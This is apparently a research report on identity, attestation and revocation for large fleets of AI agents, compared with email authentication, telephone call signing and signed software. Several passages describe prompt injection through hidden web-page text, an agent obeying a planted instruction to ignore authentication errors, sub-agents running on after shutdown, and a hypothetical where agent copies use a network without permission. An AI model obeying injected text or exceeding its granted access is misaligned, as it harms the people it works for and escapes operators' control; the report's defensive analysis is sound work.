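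If every device has up to four children, 5,000 devices fit into a tree with six levels below the first device. All the devices on a level can work at the same time, so the duration depends mainly on the number of levels. In simulations with up to a million devices, Asokan and colleagues found that the duration grew logarithmically with the number of devices in trees, and in proportion to it when the devices were connected in a single chain.

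Later schemes changed what the verifier learns and how much it has to trust the devices. *SANA* uses a signature method that lets anyone check the combined result, and the time this takes does not depend on the number of devices. *One For All* (2025) analysed *SANA* with software for finding flaws in protocols. It found attacks under some assumptions about critical details that *SANA* had left out, and proved the scheme secure under others.

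*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, also protects devices from dishonest administrators of the cloud service that manages them. In a simulation, attesting 100,000 devices took 3.2 seconds when each had two children and 1.7 seconds when each had eight. The scheme was slower than SEDA because it relies on a security chip in every device. The simulation may understate these times, since a separate test of a single path took 5.3 seconds for only five levels.

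These results don't transfer easily to a fleet of agents. The importer's instances arrive at 8.3 a second and soon leave, and *Remote Attestation* (2021) notes that rebuilding a tree takes a lot of work when its members keep changing. Hsu and colleagues suggest a full check every 30 to 60 minutes, with each device checking itself every few seconds in between. Most six-minute instances would miss every full check. The carrier also has less need for a tree, because it can reach every instance directly and needs only about ten workers to attest them one at a time.

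An operator that serves many carriers could still benefit from combining the results, because it could send each carrier one signed statement that all 3,000 running instances use version 2 instead of 3,000 separate reports. But if one instance fails, the carriers need to know which. According to *ERASMUS* (2017), collective schemes report anything from a single yes or no to the state of every device. SEDA can also list the devices that failed, though its messages then grow with the number of failures.

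SEDA can also check only a sample of devices. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% is enough to estimate the share of sound devices to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. They describe this as assurance about the whole swarm, which is too generous, because a 9% sample would miss a single compromised device 91% of the time.

### Why identical software can behave differently

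A thermostat that runs the approved program will mostly do what its makers tested. If it misbehaves, someone has often changed the program, and attestation can detect that by checking the program's fingerprint. An attacker could still change the program just after the check, a problem that *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) tries to solve. But an attacker can hijack an AI agent through a web page without changing its program, so the fingerprint stays correct.

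Some designs extend attestation to more of what an agent reads. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and the agent's standing instructions with approved versions before the model runs. This would detect instructions that an employee had secretly rewritten. But in the paper's simulation the check happens only once, when a request enters the system, so it would not cover a web page the agent read later.

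*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also includes the user's input and the final result in the signed report. To save time, the system reuses its earlier measurements of parts that haven't changed, such as the model. The report is good evidence of which input led to which result. But each of the 5,000 instances has a different input, so the carrier has no list of approved fingerprints to check the inputs' fingerprints against, and someone would have to read the inputs themselves. The method is better for tracing a bad booking afterwards than for deciding whether to accept a booking.

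*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an agent's behaviour over time against what its declared model should do, to catch operators that secretly substitute another model. An agent that runs for months provides plenty of evidence for this comparison, but an instance that makes 100 requests and stops provides very little.

Another approach is to check each action against the task. A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) monitors whether the agent stays within the limits of its task. An instance that books freight has no reason to open payroll files, so the monitor could stop it if it tried. The carrier can't do this itself, because the monitor has to run on the operator's machines. The method also depends on how well someone has described the task. It might not stop the instance that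 declared the lamps as furniture, because booking crates was its job.

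## Switching off thousands of instances

Suppose the importer discovers that instance 1742 is declaring batteries as furniture. The operator can end the program within seconds, but a thief may have copied its credential, and any sub-agents it started have credentials of their own. The importer also has to get the carriers to refuse those credentials.

An issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials, issue short-lived credentials, or cancel a credential higher up the chain so that everything issued under it fails. The table assumes that carriers download new information once a minute.

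| Method | Longest delay | Regular work | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| List cancelled instances | 1 minute | One download a minute per carrier | Only the listed instances |
| Let credentials expire | The credential's full lifetime | The issuer signs every renewal | Any instance that can't renew |
| Cancel the principal | 1 minute | One look-up a minute per principal | The whole fleet |

### Listing cancelled credentials

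The importer's server gives every credential a number and publishes a file that shows which numbers it has cancelled. The file needs only one bit per credential, so a list for 5,000 instances is 625 bytes. With 50 carriers, the server handles 50 downloads a minute. It can drop each entry once the credential's original expiry date has passed.

To avoid the one-minute delay, a carrier could check every request with the importer's server. At the fleet's peak, that would mean about 833 checks a second from one carrier. If the server went down, the carrier would have to refuse all bookings or accept them unchecked.

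Some carriers check only the signature and expiry date, which they can do offline. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may approve a transaction, points out that neither check shows whether anyone has cancelled the credential since it was issued. It requires either a live answer or a recent signed statement, with a maximum age that depends partly on the risk. A carrier might accept an answer up to ten minutes old for a price enquiry, but only up to ten seconds old for a payment.

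Cancelling a credential also achieves little if the agent can request another. South therefore recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity from every connected system.

### Letting credentials expire

Expiry requires no message to the carriers. The disadvantage is that a credential often remains valid after its instance has finished:

unused access = number of instances × (credential lifetime − running time)

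If credentials last 60 minutes and each agent runs for six, the fleet leaves 4,500 hours of valid but unused access (5,000 × 54 minutes). Ten-minute credentials reduce this to about 333 hours. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) does a similar calculation for 100 agents that work for two minutes, hold 15-minute tokens and repeat this 1,000 times a day. They leave more than 21,000 hours of unused access a day. These totals measure how long thieves could use stolen credentials, but don't predict how much they will steal. A credential tied to a private key is also useless without the key.

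Shorter credential lifetimes give the issuer more work. When credentials expire before the instances using them shut down, the number the issuer signs per second is the number of running instances divided by the credential lifetime in seconds, by Little's law.

| Lifetime | Credentials per fleet | Peak signing rate | Unused access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5,000 | 8.3 a second | 4,500 hours |
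| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 8.3 a second | 333 hours |
| 1 minute | about 30,000 | 50 a second | at most 83 hours |
| 10 seconds | about 180,000 | 300 a second | at most 14 hours |

An ordinary server can sign 300 credentials a second, but keeping it available is harder. If credentials last ten seconds, a ten-second outage can stop all 3,000 running instances. With 60-minute credentials, the same outage delays only new instances.

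Even a one-minute credential can last too long for a fast agent. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) multiplies an agent's request rate by the credential's lifetime to get the largest number of unauthorised requests it can make. Someone who clicks once a second can make 60 in a minute, but an agent that makes 100 requests a second can make 6,000.

Parakhin instead proposes limiting how many times each credential can be used. After, say, 50 requests, the agent has to get a new one, and the issuer refuses if it has cancelled the agent's access. In a simulation, this allowed 50 unauthorised requests, compared with 500 when the issuer notified everyone at once and 6,000 when credentials expired after 60 time steps. These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, so they illustrate the formula more than they test it. The limit also depends on who counts the requests, because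 a hijacked instance can't be trusted to count its own, and 50 carriers counting separately could together accept 2,500.

### Cancelling the principal's credential

When instance 1742 makes a booking, the carrier follows the signatures from the instance to the importer, and from the importer to whoever verified it. If the verifier has cancelled the importer's certificate, the check fails for all 5,000 instances. A carrier that deals with 40 firms needs the current status of only 40 certificates, even if those firms run 200,000 instances.

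This is the only one of the three methods that works against a thief who has stolen the importer's private key. Suppose the thief issues credentials at the fleet's usual rate, perhaps to avoid attention, and the importer takes 30 minutes to notice:

8.33 credentials a second × 1,800 seconds ≈ 15,000 credentials

The importer can't list these, because the thief signed them on another computer and the importer has never seen their numbers. Short lifetimes don't help much either. If every credential lasted ten minutes, about 5,000 would still be valid when the importer noticed, and the thief could keep signing more. A faster thief could sign all 15,000 within seconds. The thief also chooses the expiry dates, so carriers should refuse any credential that lasts longer than an agreed maximum.

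The importer can limit the damage by keeping its main key offline and using it once a day to authorise a lesser key, which signs the instances' credentials. If someone steals the lesser key, the importer can cancel it and authorise another without going through identity proofing again. It could also use ten lesser keys for 500 instances each, so that cancelling one leaves the other 4,500 running. Artis's design similarly lets an administrator cancel one token, one agent, one task or a whole chain of delegation. Artis specifies that a cancellation should spread in under 30 seconds but gives no measurements.

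### Sending cancellations quickly

Carriers would learn of a cancellation sooner if the issuer notified them. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for such notices in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one company sends signed security messages to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages such as "session revoked". The issuer can push each message to a carrier or let the carrier collect it, and the carrier acknowledges receipt.

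The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* covers "human or robotic users", and the Foundation's *Call notes* (2025) show that the working group was discussing rules specific to agents when it finished the standards. The Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* describes a test in which eight production-ready products worked together. Another document, which sets the minimum features for compatible products, is unfinished. The group decided in September to revise it and restart the review, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

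An acknowledged cancellation may still have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Keycloak sent cancellations to two receivers, each of which passed them on to four gateways, the programs that decide whether to let an agent's request through. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored every message, but its gateways kept using their old answers. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 requests got through, and all 112 changed a file or a database. A second set of machines gave identical results.

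The proportion is close to half only because the researchers cut off half the gateways, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The experiment measured whether cancellations took effect, but not how quickly. Still, it shows that the importer shouldn't treat an acknowledgement as proof that its agents have stopped. Liu and colleagues would count a cancellation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing requests and a separate check finds no further changes.

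They repeated the test with an AI agent that could react to refusals. When the cancellation worked, the agent made 31 further requests across 20 runs, all of which failed. When the cancellation didn't reach the gateway, the agent made 344 further requests and caused 145 changes.

A carrier with 20 servers could have the same problem if one of them kept an old answer. Sending the message again may not help, because the issuer has already recorded it as delivered. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed system for registering agents, would require every status check to report where its answer came from and how old it is. A server could then refuse bookings when its answer is too old, even if it can't reach the issuer.

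### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping instance 17 doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents. In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposes that a sub-agent's credential must expire no later than its parent's. If instance 17's credential expires at 10:06, its sub-agents' credentials expire by 10:06 too. But if the importer stops instance 17 at 10:01, the sub-agents can continue for up to five more minutes.

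Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls these leftover sub-agents "zombie agents" and proposes that they should need continual proof that their parent is still active:

1. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent includes the latest heartbeat in each request and signs the request with its own key.
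3. The carrier uses a saved copy of the parent's public key to check the heartbeat, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

Once the parent stops, all its sub-agents lose access within

30 seconds + 10 seconds + any error in the carrier's clock

The carrier doesn't have to contact anyone. Heartbeats for the importer's 3,000 running instances would use about 50 kilobytes a second. Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings and describes this as a 90-fold improvement, but that is relative to tokens that last an hour. The improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold.

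In a test with real language models, Deochake shut down an agent that had five workers. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds of the test and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats and a shorter time limit, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, one worker obeyed a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors, but all ten of its attempts failed.

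The method doesn't stop a thief who has the parent's signing key, because the thief can sign new heartbeats. It can also stop honest agents. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats got lost, carriers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, or about 750 of the importer's 500,000. If the parent's connection failed, all its sub-agents would lose access.

Deochake suggests that a parent can stop one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. This looks unreliable because all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, and a hijacked sub-agent could copy it from another.

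### Work left half done

Cancelling a credential may not stop work the carrier has already accepted. Suppose an instance submits a booking at 10:04, the importer cancels the instance's access at 10:10, and the carrier confirms the day's bookings at midnight. If the carrier checks the credential only when it receives the booking, it will still confirm the booking.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that the service has to check the agent's authority again when an action takes effect. In small tests without real outside services, delayed actions went ahead when the researchers only cancelled the task, and when they withdrew the authority without adding this second check. The service refused the actions when the researchers both withdrew the authority and added the check. The importer should also ask each carrier what is still waiting. If any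 service can't answer, Zhu and Wang would report the result as unknown instead of assuming after a while that everything has stopped.

Stopping the fleet suddenly could leave the importer paying for trucks to carry crates that have no place on a ship. If each crate needs a truck, a place on a ship and insurance, and arranging all three takes 12 seconds, then by Little's law an importer handling 8.33 crates per second has 8.33 × 12 ≈ 100 half-arranged crates at any moment. If the importer is stopping the fleet because of a harmless fault, it can forbid new crates and give the instances 30 seconds to finish. After a theft, the thief could use the same 30 seconds, so it is safer for an employee to complete or cancel the bookings from the carrier's records, using a login that doesn't depend on the cancelled certificate.

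Some agents also work for more than one party. Suppose the importer and a sister company share an agent that fills in customs forms. If the importer cancels everything it has authorised, the sister company may lose the agent too. *VERA* (2026) proposes cancelling one delegation at a time, so that an agent keeps working if another party has authorised it. Zhu and Wang add that the agent must explicitly switch to the other party's authority. Otherwise it could finish the importer's cancelled work using the sister company's permission.

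### Who may order a shutdown

If the carrier blocks the importer because of one hijacked instance, it may stop 2,999 innocent ones. This can still be sensible. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that a shutdown would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping the fleet. A shutdown is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* > *C*

If a hijacker could spend the importer's full $3 million and a stoppage costs $20,000, the carrier should act on any alarm with more than about a 0.7% chance of being genuine. Most shutdowns could then be false alarms, so the carrier needs a quick way to reverse them. It should usually suspend the importer first and cancel only after an investigation. *OpenAgenet* distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. It would also record the reason and time of every change and allow only authorised parties to make changes.

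The harm from a shutdown also depends on who orders it. A carrier that refuses the importer loses some business, and the importer can go to another carrier. If the verifier cancels the importer's certificate, the importer loses access to all 50 carriers, while the verifier loses almost nothing. The verifier should therefore need stronger evidence than a single carrier does, unless the importer asks for the cancellation.

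In the Chinese identity system, the state holds this power. He and colleagues call it a "pseudonymous kill switch" and acknowledge that only rules, not technology, stop the State Information Center from using it without a government agency's request. They say that four questions remain unsettled:

- **Which agencies may make a request?** A system that accepts requests only from a few agencies investigating serious crime is very different from one that also accepts them from any local office.
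- **Does an order cancel existing credentials or only prevent new ones?** If it only prevents new ones, agents that are already running can continue. If it cancels existing ones, they fail at the next call on which a service checks them, but services that don't ask for proof won't notice.
- **How can the principal appeal?** A firm that runs a fleet every day would lose seven days' work during a week-long appeal, even if it won.
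- **Will anyone publish how often this happens?** Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the authorities use the power rarely or routinely.

He and colleagues recommend public statistics, an independent oversight body and regular reviews of the rules, all of which they say the system still needs. When sub-agents share their parent's key, nobody can cancel one without also stopping the parent and the other sub-agents.

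A private scheme can answer the same questions in its contracts. For example, a contract might let the carrier suspend the importer immediately for up to 24 hours, as long as the carrier names the instances involved and shows the importer its evidence. Someone who took no part in the original decision would have to approve any extension. The importer could then appeal to a person outside the carrier, with a deadline of days rather than months.

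The importer also needs a way to request a shutdown without its usual key. If a thief has that key, a signed request to restore the fleet could come from the importer or the thief. The verifier should therefore agree with the importer in advance on a second key or a named contact. It should check any request made this way carefully, since a competitor might pose as that contact to shut the importer down.

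## How verifying the principal fails, and what email, telephone calls and signed software show

The carrier can bill, limit or suspend the importer on the assumption that the company named in the certificate controls the agents, but sometimes someone else does.

### Straw principals

A *straw principal* passes the identity check on behalf of someone else. Suppose a fraudster banned by the carriers pays a student 500 dollars to register a company, show a passport and join the video call. Every document is genuine, so the verifier has no forgery to detect. The student then gives the fraudster the company's key.

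He and colleagues argue that a victim can get a legal remedy only if the agent's action can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. Close monitoring may still leave the victim with nobody to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone, and preventive limits always miss something. But they acknowledge that this person may not be the one responsible. A carrier that follows the signatures to the student finds a defendant who has no money and may know very little about the fraud.

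Verifying the principal only once makes a straw more valuable. If the carrier demanded a different verified person for every agent, a fleet of 5,000 would cost the fraudster 2.5 million dollars in straws. When one check covers the whole fleet, the student's 500 dollars works out at ten cents an agent:

cost per agent = price of the straw ÷ number of agents the straw covers

The cost falls further with each new fleet the fraudster starts under the same name. If 50 carriers rely on one shared verifier, the student only has to pass its check once to reach all of them.

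The best remedy is to ask who owns the company and where its money goes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, set out a detailed version in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from May. Before accepting calls from another provider, a telephone company would have to ask for:

- the name of everyone who owns at least 10% of it
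- its bank and account details
- any investigations of its owners or managers in the past five years
- a real place of business, which rules out mailboxes and addresses that unrelated companies share

A verifier could ask the importer the same questions and compare the answers with those of other applicants. Thirty new companies with one bank account would deserve a closer look. But the student really can own the whole company, and a private agreement with the fraudster won't appear in any register. The bank may eventually see the money move on, but the verifier probably won't. A low starting limit therefore still helps, because it reduces what the fraudster gets for 500 dollars. But a patient fraudster can pay the bills for a few months until the carrier raises the limit.

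### Markets in verified accounts

A principal can also pass the check honestly and sell or rent out the account later. For example, a firm that has stopped trading may no longer need a certificate that is valid for another ten months. Dealers can collect such accounts and replace each one that a service bans, as the resellers who supplied access to Claude did.

The verifier can repeat the check when something important changes, such as the device that holds the key, the bank account or the usual number of agents. A repeated face check costs only a dollar or two. The verifier can also require the principal to keep its key in a chip that doesn't release it, so that the seller can't simply email the key to a buyer.

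Neither measure does much to stop people from renting out their accounts. The seller can keep the chip, repeat the face check whenever the verifier asks and sign credentials for the buyer's agents for a monthly fee. To the carrier, this looks the same as a firm hiring a contractor. A contract can make the seller liable for everything the agents do, which should at least raise the price. A seller who expects a 10% chance of owing 20,000 dollars would want more than 2,000 dollars for the account. A seller who has no assets, or lives where the carrier can't sue, may still accept much less.

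Hiding the principal's name makes this trade harder to notice. In the Chinese system, a wholesaler learns only that some verified person is behind an agent. If one person rented out an identity to 40 buyers, the State Information Center could see an unusual number of agents under one reference, but no wholesaler could.

### A stolen signing key

A thief who copies the importer's private key can sign thousands of credentials before the importer notices, and the carriers will treat them all as genuine. The importer can make copying much harder by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs statements but never reveals the key. The thief then needs continued access to the importer's systems to sign credentials, and can no longer sign them once the importer disconnects the device.

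The importer could also record a fingerprint of every credential in a public log, and carriers could refuse any credential that isn't there. A thief would then have to publish forged credentials in the log, where the importer's software could find them within minutes. Browsers such as Chrome already require something similar for websites' certificates.

The hardware device doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the computer that sends it requests, since it will sign the intruder's requests too. A log helps only if someone compares it with the importer's own records. The log would also show competitors how many agents the importer runs, and when it runs them.

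### Genuine agents that follow a stranger's instructions

When hostile text misleads an agent, every check in the scheme can still succeed. Copying makes the problem larger, because instances that run the same model with similar instructions are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose 4,000 instances read one port's web page, and text hidden there works 2% of the time, so that about 80 instances obey it. If each can spend $2,000, the attacker can direct up to $160,000 of bookings.

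The importer can reduce this risk by using one instance to read web pages and another to make bookings. The first instance visits the page and fills in a form with a price, a date and a carrier's number. An ordinary program checks that the price is a number, so that field can't carry instructions, and that the carrier is on an approved list. The program then passes the form to the second instance, which makes the booking without seeing the page.

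A false price can still get through, and many tasks need free text. A customs form has to describe what is in the crate, and a field that fits "lamps with lithium batteries" also fits a short instruction. The importer still needs spending caps and human approval for the largest actions. Verifying the principal does help afterwards, because the carrier has a contract that can settle who pays for the 80 bookings.

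### Agents with no identifiable principal

Some agents have no principal who can be verified. A company may close while its agents keep running on prepaid hosting, or someone may run a freely available model on a machine rented under a false name.

Several agents can also work together when only some of them have a known principal. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household whose Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection. Someone taps "Yes", and Claude starts 17 copies, which consult agents from other companies. The connection they set up uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents have long since stopped running. The one that approved the connection called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody will claim it. The household is easy to identify, but it may have had no way of knowing what that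 agent would do.

The carrier can refuse unidentified agents or let them do only harmless things, such as asking for prices. If an unidentified agent's request comes through a known company, the carrier can hold that company responsible. These measures protect only the services that use them. The agent can go to a less careful service, or act through a front person or another agent whose principal is in good standing.

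### Email: identifying the domain

Three older systems also verify a sender instead of judging every item, and email is the largest. Anyone can write any address in the "From" line of a message. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains three standards that help receivers detect this. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the owner's server signs each message, and the receiver looks up the public key in the domain name system. SPF checks an address that readers don't normally see, and a missing DKIM signature may only mean that the domain doesn't sign its mail. DMARC closes these gaps by requiring the visible domain to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner publish whether receivers should deliver failing messages as usual ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine")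 or refuse them ("reject").

Fewer than 5% of domains used DMARC before 2019. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day would have to use all three standards from 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* attributes a 75% fall in such messages to an earlier rule that required some form of authentication. In November 2025, Google began to reject more of the mail that broke its rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

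This is strong evidence that a large receiver can make senders identify themselves, but much weaker evidence about fraud, because the total of unauthenticated messages also falls when a spammer registers a domain and signs every message.

Many senders did only what the bulk-sender rules required, and those rules accept a DMARC policy of "none". In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the million most popular in July. Only 46.9% of them, or about 215,000, had a policy that receivers should quarantine or reject every message that failed, and 58,064 had published exactly the same minimal record. The share with an enforced policy had fallen slightly over the previous month.

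A stricter rule had a larger effect, though on a smaller group. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to its "reject" policy. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to more than 91% in eighteen months. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* describes a vendor's report that the share of phishing emails accepted by US receivers fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%. The report found the largest falls in countries with strict mandates, though other improvements in filtering may explain part of them.

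Even perfect authentication would leave much fraud undetected. The security company Darktrace found more than 32 million phishing emails in its customers' mail in 2025, and 70% of them passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. The figure was 62% in an earlier Darktrace analysis, reported in Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). The share could rise without DMARC getting worse, because if receivers reject more forged messages before Darktrace examines the mail, more of the remaining phishing emails will be ones that pass.

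Only about 5% of the 2025 messages came from newly created domains. Most of the attackers who passed must therefore have used older ones, and hijacked accounts are a likely source. A hijacked account is like the genuine agent that obeys a stranger. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that wire-transfer fraud by email rose 88% that quarter, with an average attempt of $61,732.

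Strict checks can also block honest senders. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that receivers sometimes reject correctly authenticated mail because of faults in the domain name system. A carrier that has to download an operator's keys could turn away honest agents in the same way.

Länge and colleagues found two gaps in DMARC policies that a carrier should avoid copying. An owner can protect example.com but leave its subdomains open, so an attacker can write from a nonexistent subdomain such as support.example.com. An owner can also apply "quarantine" to only half the messages that fail, which an attacker can get around by sending more. A fleet of agents would make the second gap even easier to exploit. If a carrier phased in its checks by applying them to a random half of requests, an attacker would only have to start twice as many agents.

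### Telephone calls: when the verifier earns money from the caller

Callers can falsify the number that appears on the other person's phone. In the United States, telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make this harder. The company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number, its own name and a one-letter code for how much it knows about the customer. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the code to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

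This is close to the arrangement in which an operator vouches for its principals. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), decides which telephone companies may sign calls. Those companies vouch for hundreds of millions of customers whom nobody else in the system has checked. The table uses figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which cover calls received by hundreds of telephone companies that use TransNexus software.

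| Level | What the signing company claims to know | Share of calls received | Robocalls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer, and the customer's right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | The customer, but not the right to use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Neither, as with many calls from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The letters do carry some information, since an A-level call is about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a C-level one. But A-level calls are so common that they still make up roughly 39% of the robocalls in the table. The FCC quotes Numeracle, which sells identity services for callers, as finding that 48% of illegal calls had an A. TransNexus found that 71% of all calls signed by the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls had an A.

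Some of those A's are correct. A company that makes illegal sales calls from a number it rents is entitled to an A, because the letter describes the caller's right to the number, not the purpose of the call. Others are wrong. When the American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, more than half had an A or a B. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 calls that displayed false numbers and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers.

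Telephone companies have a financial reason not to check their customers carefully. As Numeracle told the FCC, they earn money from the volume of calls they carry, so a careful check can lose them a customer. Until recently, a careless check had few consequences for them. According to STI-GA (2026), 99 companies lost the token they need to sign calls in 2025 because they hadn't paid their fees, and another 99 failures to supply revenue data led to the same penalty. Only seven companies lost their tokens because the FCC had deleted them from its database of approved providers. The FCC says that STI-GA has never permanently withdrawn a token on its own initiative for bad signing, though it did contact some companies after complaints, and they corrected the problem.

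The worst companies don't seem hard to find, but removing them is harder. An analysis by the conference-call company ZipDX, which the FCC cites, traced 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 companies. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 database entries, but STI-GA found only 52 companies that might have to lose their tokens. Some had another entry under the name of an affiliate or owner, and others quickly filed again. A telephone company can return under a new name, much like the fraudster with the student.

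Receivers also still accept unsigned calls. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August, the highest share it had recorded. TNS (2026) reports that in 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest telephone companies was signed, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Part of the reason is that the signatures don't work on older networks that don't use internet technology.

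Whether STIR/SHAKEN has succeeded depends on what one expects of it. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups, note that the FCC decided in 2022 to judge it by how well it authenticates callers' numbers rather than by whether it reduces illegal calls. STI-GA makes the more modest claim that signatures make calls quicker to trace, because each one identifies the company that signed it. Faster tracing helps only if someone acts on the result. Other companies kept carrying calls from a provider called SK Teleco despite numerous traces that led to it.

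The FCC has begun to penalize companies that ignore such traces. In November it removed eight that hadn't answered repeated requests for information, and gave the rest of the industry two days to block their calls. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has removed more than 1,400 since January 2025. Its proposal from May would also make companies refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. The FCC justifies checking telephone companies more strictly than callers by pointing out that its database lists 10,872 companies, compared with 471 million telephone connections. The carrier has the same reason to check principals, who are fewer than their agents.

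### Signed software: what happens when a publisher loses its key

Windows and macOS check who published a program before they run it. A certificate authority confirms that the publisher is a registered company and issues it a certificate. The publisher signs a fingerprint of each program, and the operating system verifies the signature and can display the publisher's name. A trusted timestamp records when the publisher signed, so the program keeps working after the certificate expires.

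Criminals want these certificates because users and security software are less suspicious of signed programs. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș found 189 malicious programs that were validly signed, using 111 different certificates. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of those certificates. The study is old and its sample was small, so it is better evidence of how the abuse works than of how common it is today. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found dealers selling new certificates from about 300 dollars. The dealers had registered them with the stolen details of real companies, without the companies' knowledge.

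The industry has since made keys harder to steal. Publishers have had to keep them in secure hardware since June 2023, and new certificates have lasted at most 460 days since March 2026. Short lifetimes help less for signed software than they do for agents. In 2025 the news site BleepingComputer reported that criminals had signed malicious programs using a Microsoft service whose certificates lasted only three days. Because the signatures were timestamped, they stayed valid after the certificate expired, until someone revoked it.

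Revocation can harm the publisher's own customers. Suppose a publisher discovers in June that a thief has stolen its key, apparently in March. If the authority revokes everything signed since March, programs from February still work, but the publisher has to replace every legitimate release from the spring. If the theft happened in January, some malicious programs signed before March also still work. Revoking everything the certificate ever signed is safer, but it can stop programs that people have used for years.

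GitHub faced this problem after an intruder copied encrypted signing certificates in December 2022. GitHub found no sign that anyone had used them, but it revoked them the following February. Several Mac versions of GitHub Desktop and two versions of the text editor Atom then stopped working, and users had to install a different version. In June 2025, ConnectWise gave customers only a few days to update its remote-support software before an authority revoked the certificate. Nobody had stolen the key, but a researcher had raised concerns about how attackers could misuse the signed installer.

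An attacker may not need to steal the signing key. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to a program while the software company SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the program as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the publisher, but the company did not know about the malicious code when it signed.

### What carries over to agents

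In all three systems, a valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't show whether what they sent is safe. The carrier should expect the same of signed requests from agents. As more honest principals sign, fraudsters will too, and a growing share of fraud will arrive with valid credentials. The signature is still useful because it gives the carrier a name to which it can attach limits, complaints and bills.

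Authentication spread fastest when receivers refused traffic without it. Gmail's rules increased adoption within months, after years of voluntary adoption had failed to do the same, while telephone companies that accept unsigned calls still receive many of them. The rule must also require something useful, or principals will do the minimum, as with the 58,064 domains that have identical records. For example, a carrier could require every booking to name a verified principal and include a signature that covers the delivery address, rather than accept any signature.

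A single freight carrier has much less power than Gmail, however. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft together receive the mail of 38.6% of the popular domains that accept email, so few senders can ignore them. If one carrier demands a new credential, the importer can book with a competitor. Carriers would have to agree on the rule, or follow a company that many of them already depend on, as shops do with Visa. Such power also forces small participants to fit in with large ones. Berezin notes that it has become hard for people who set up independent mail servers to get their messages accepted.

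Agents are easier to deal with in some ways. Their requests travel over the internet, so they don't lose their signatures on old telephone equipment. Revocation should also do less lasting damage. A signed program may stay on a customer's computer for ten years, but an instance that runs for six minutes can get a new credential as soon as the importer has a new key.

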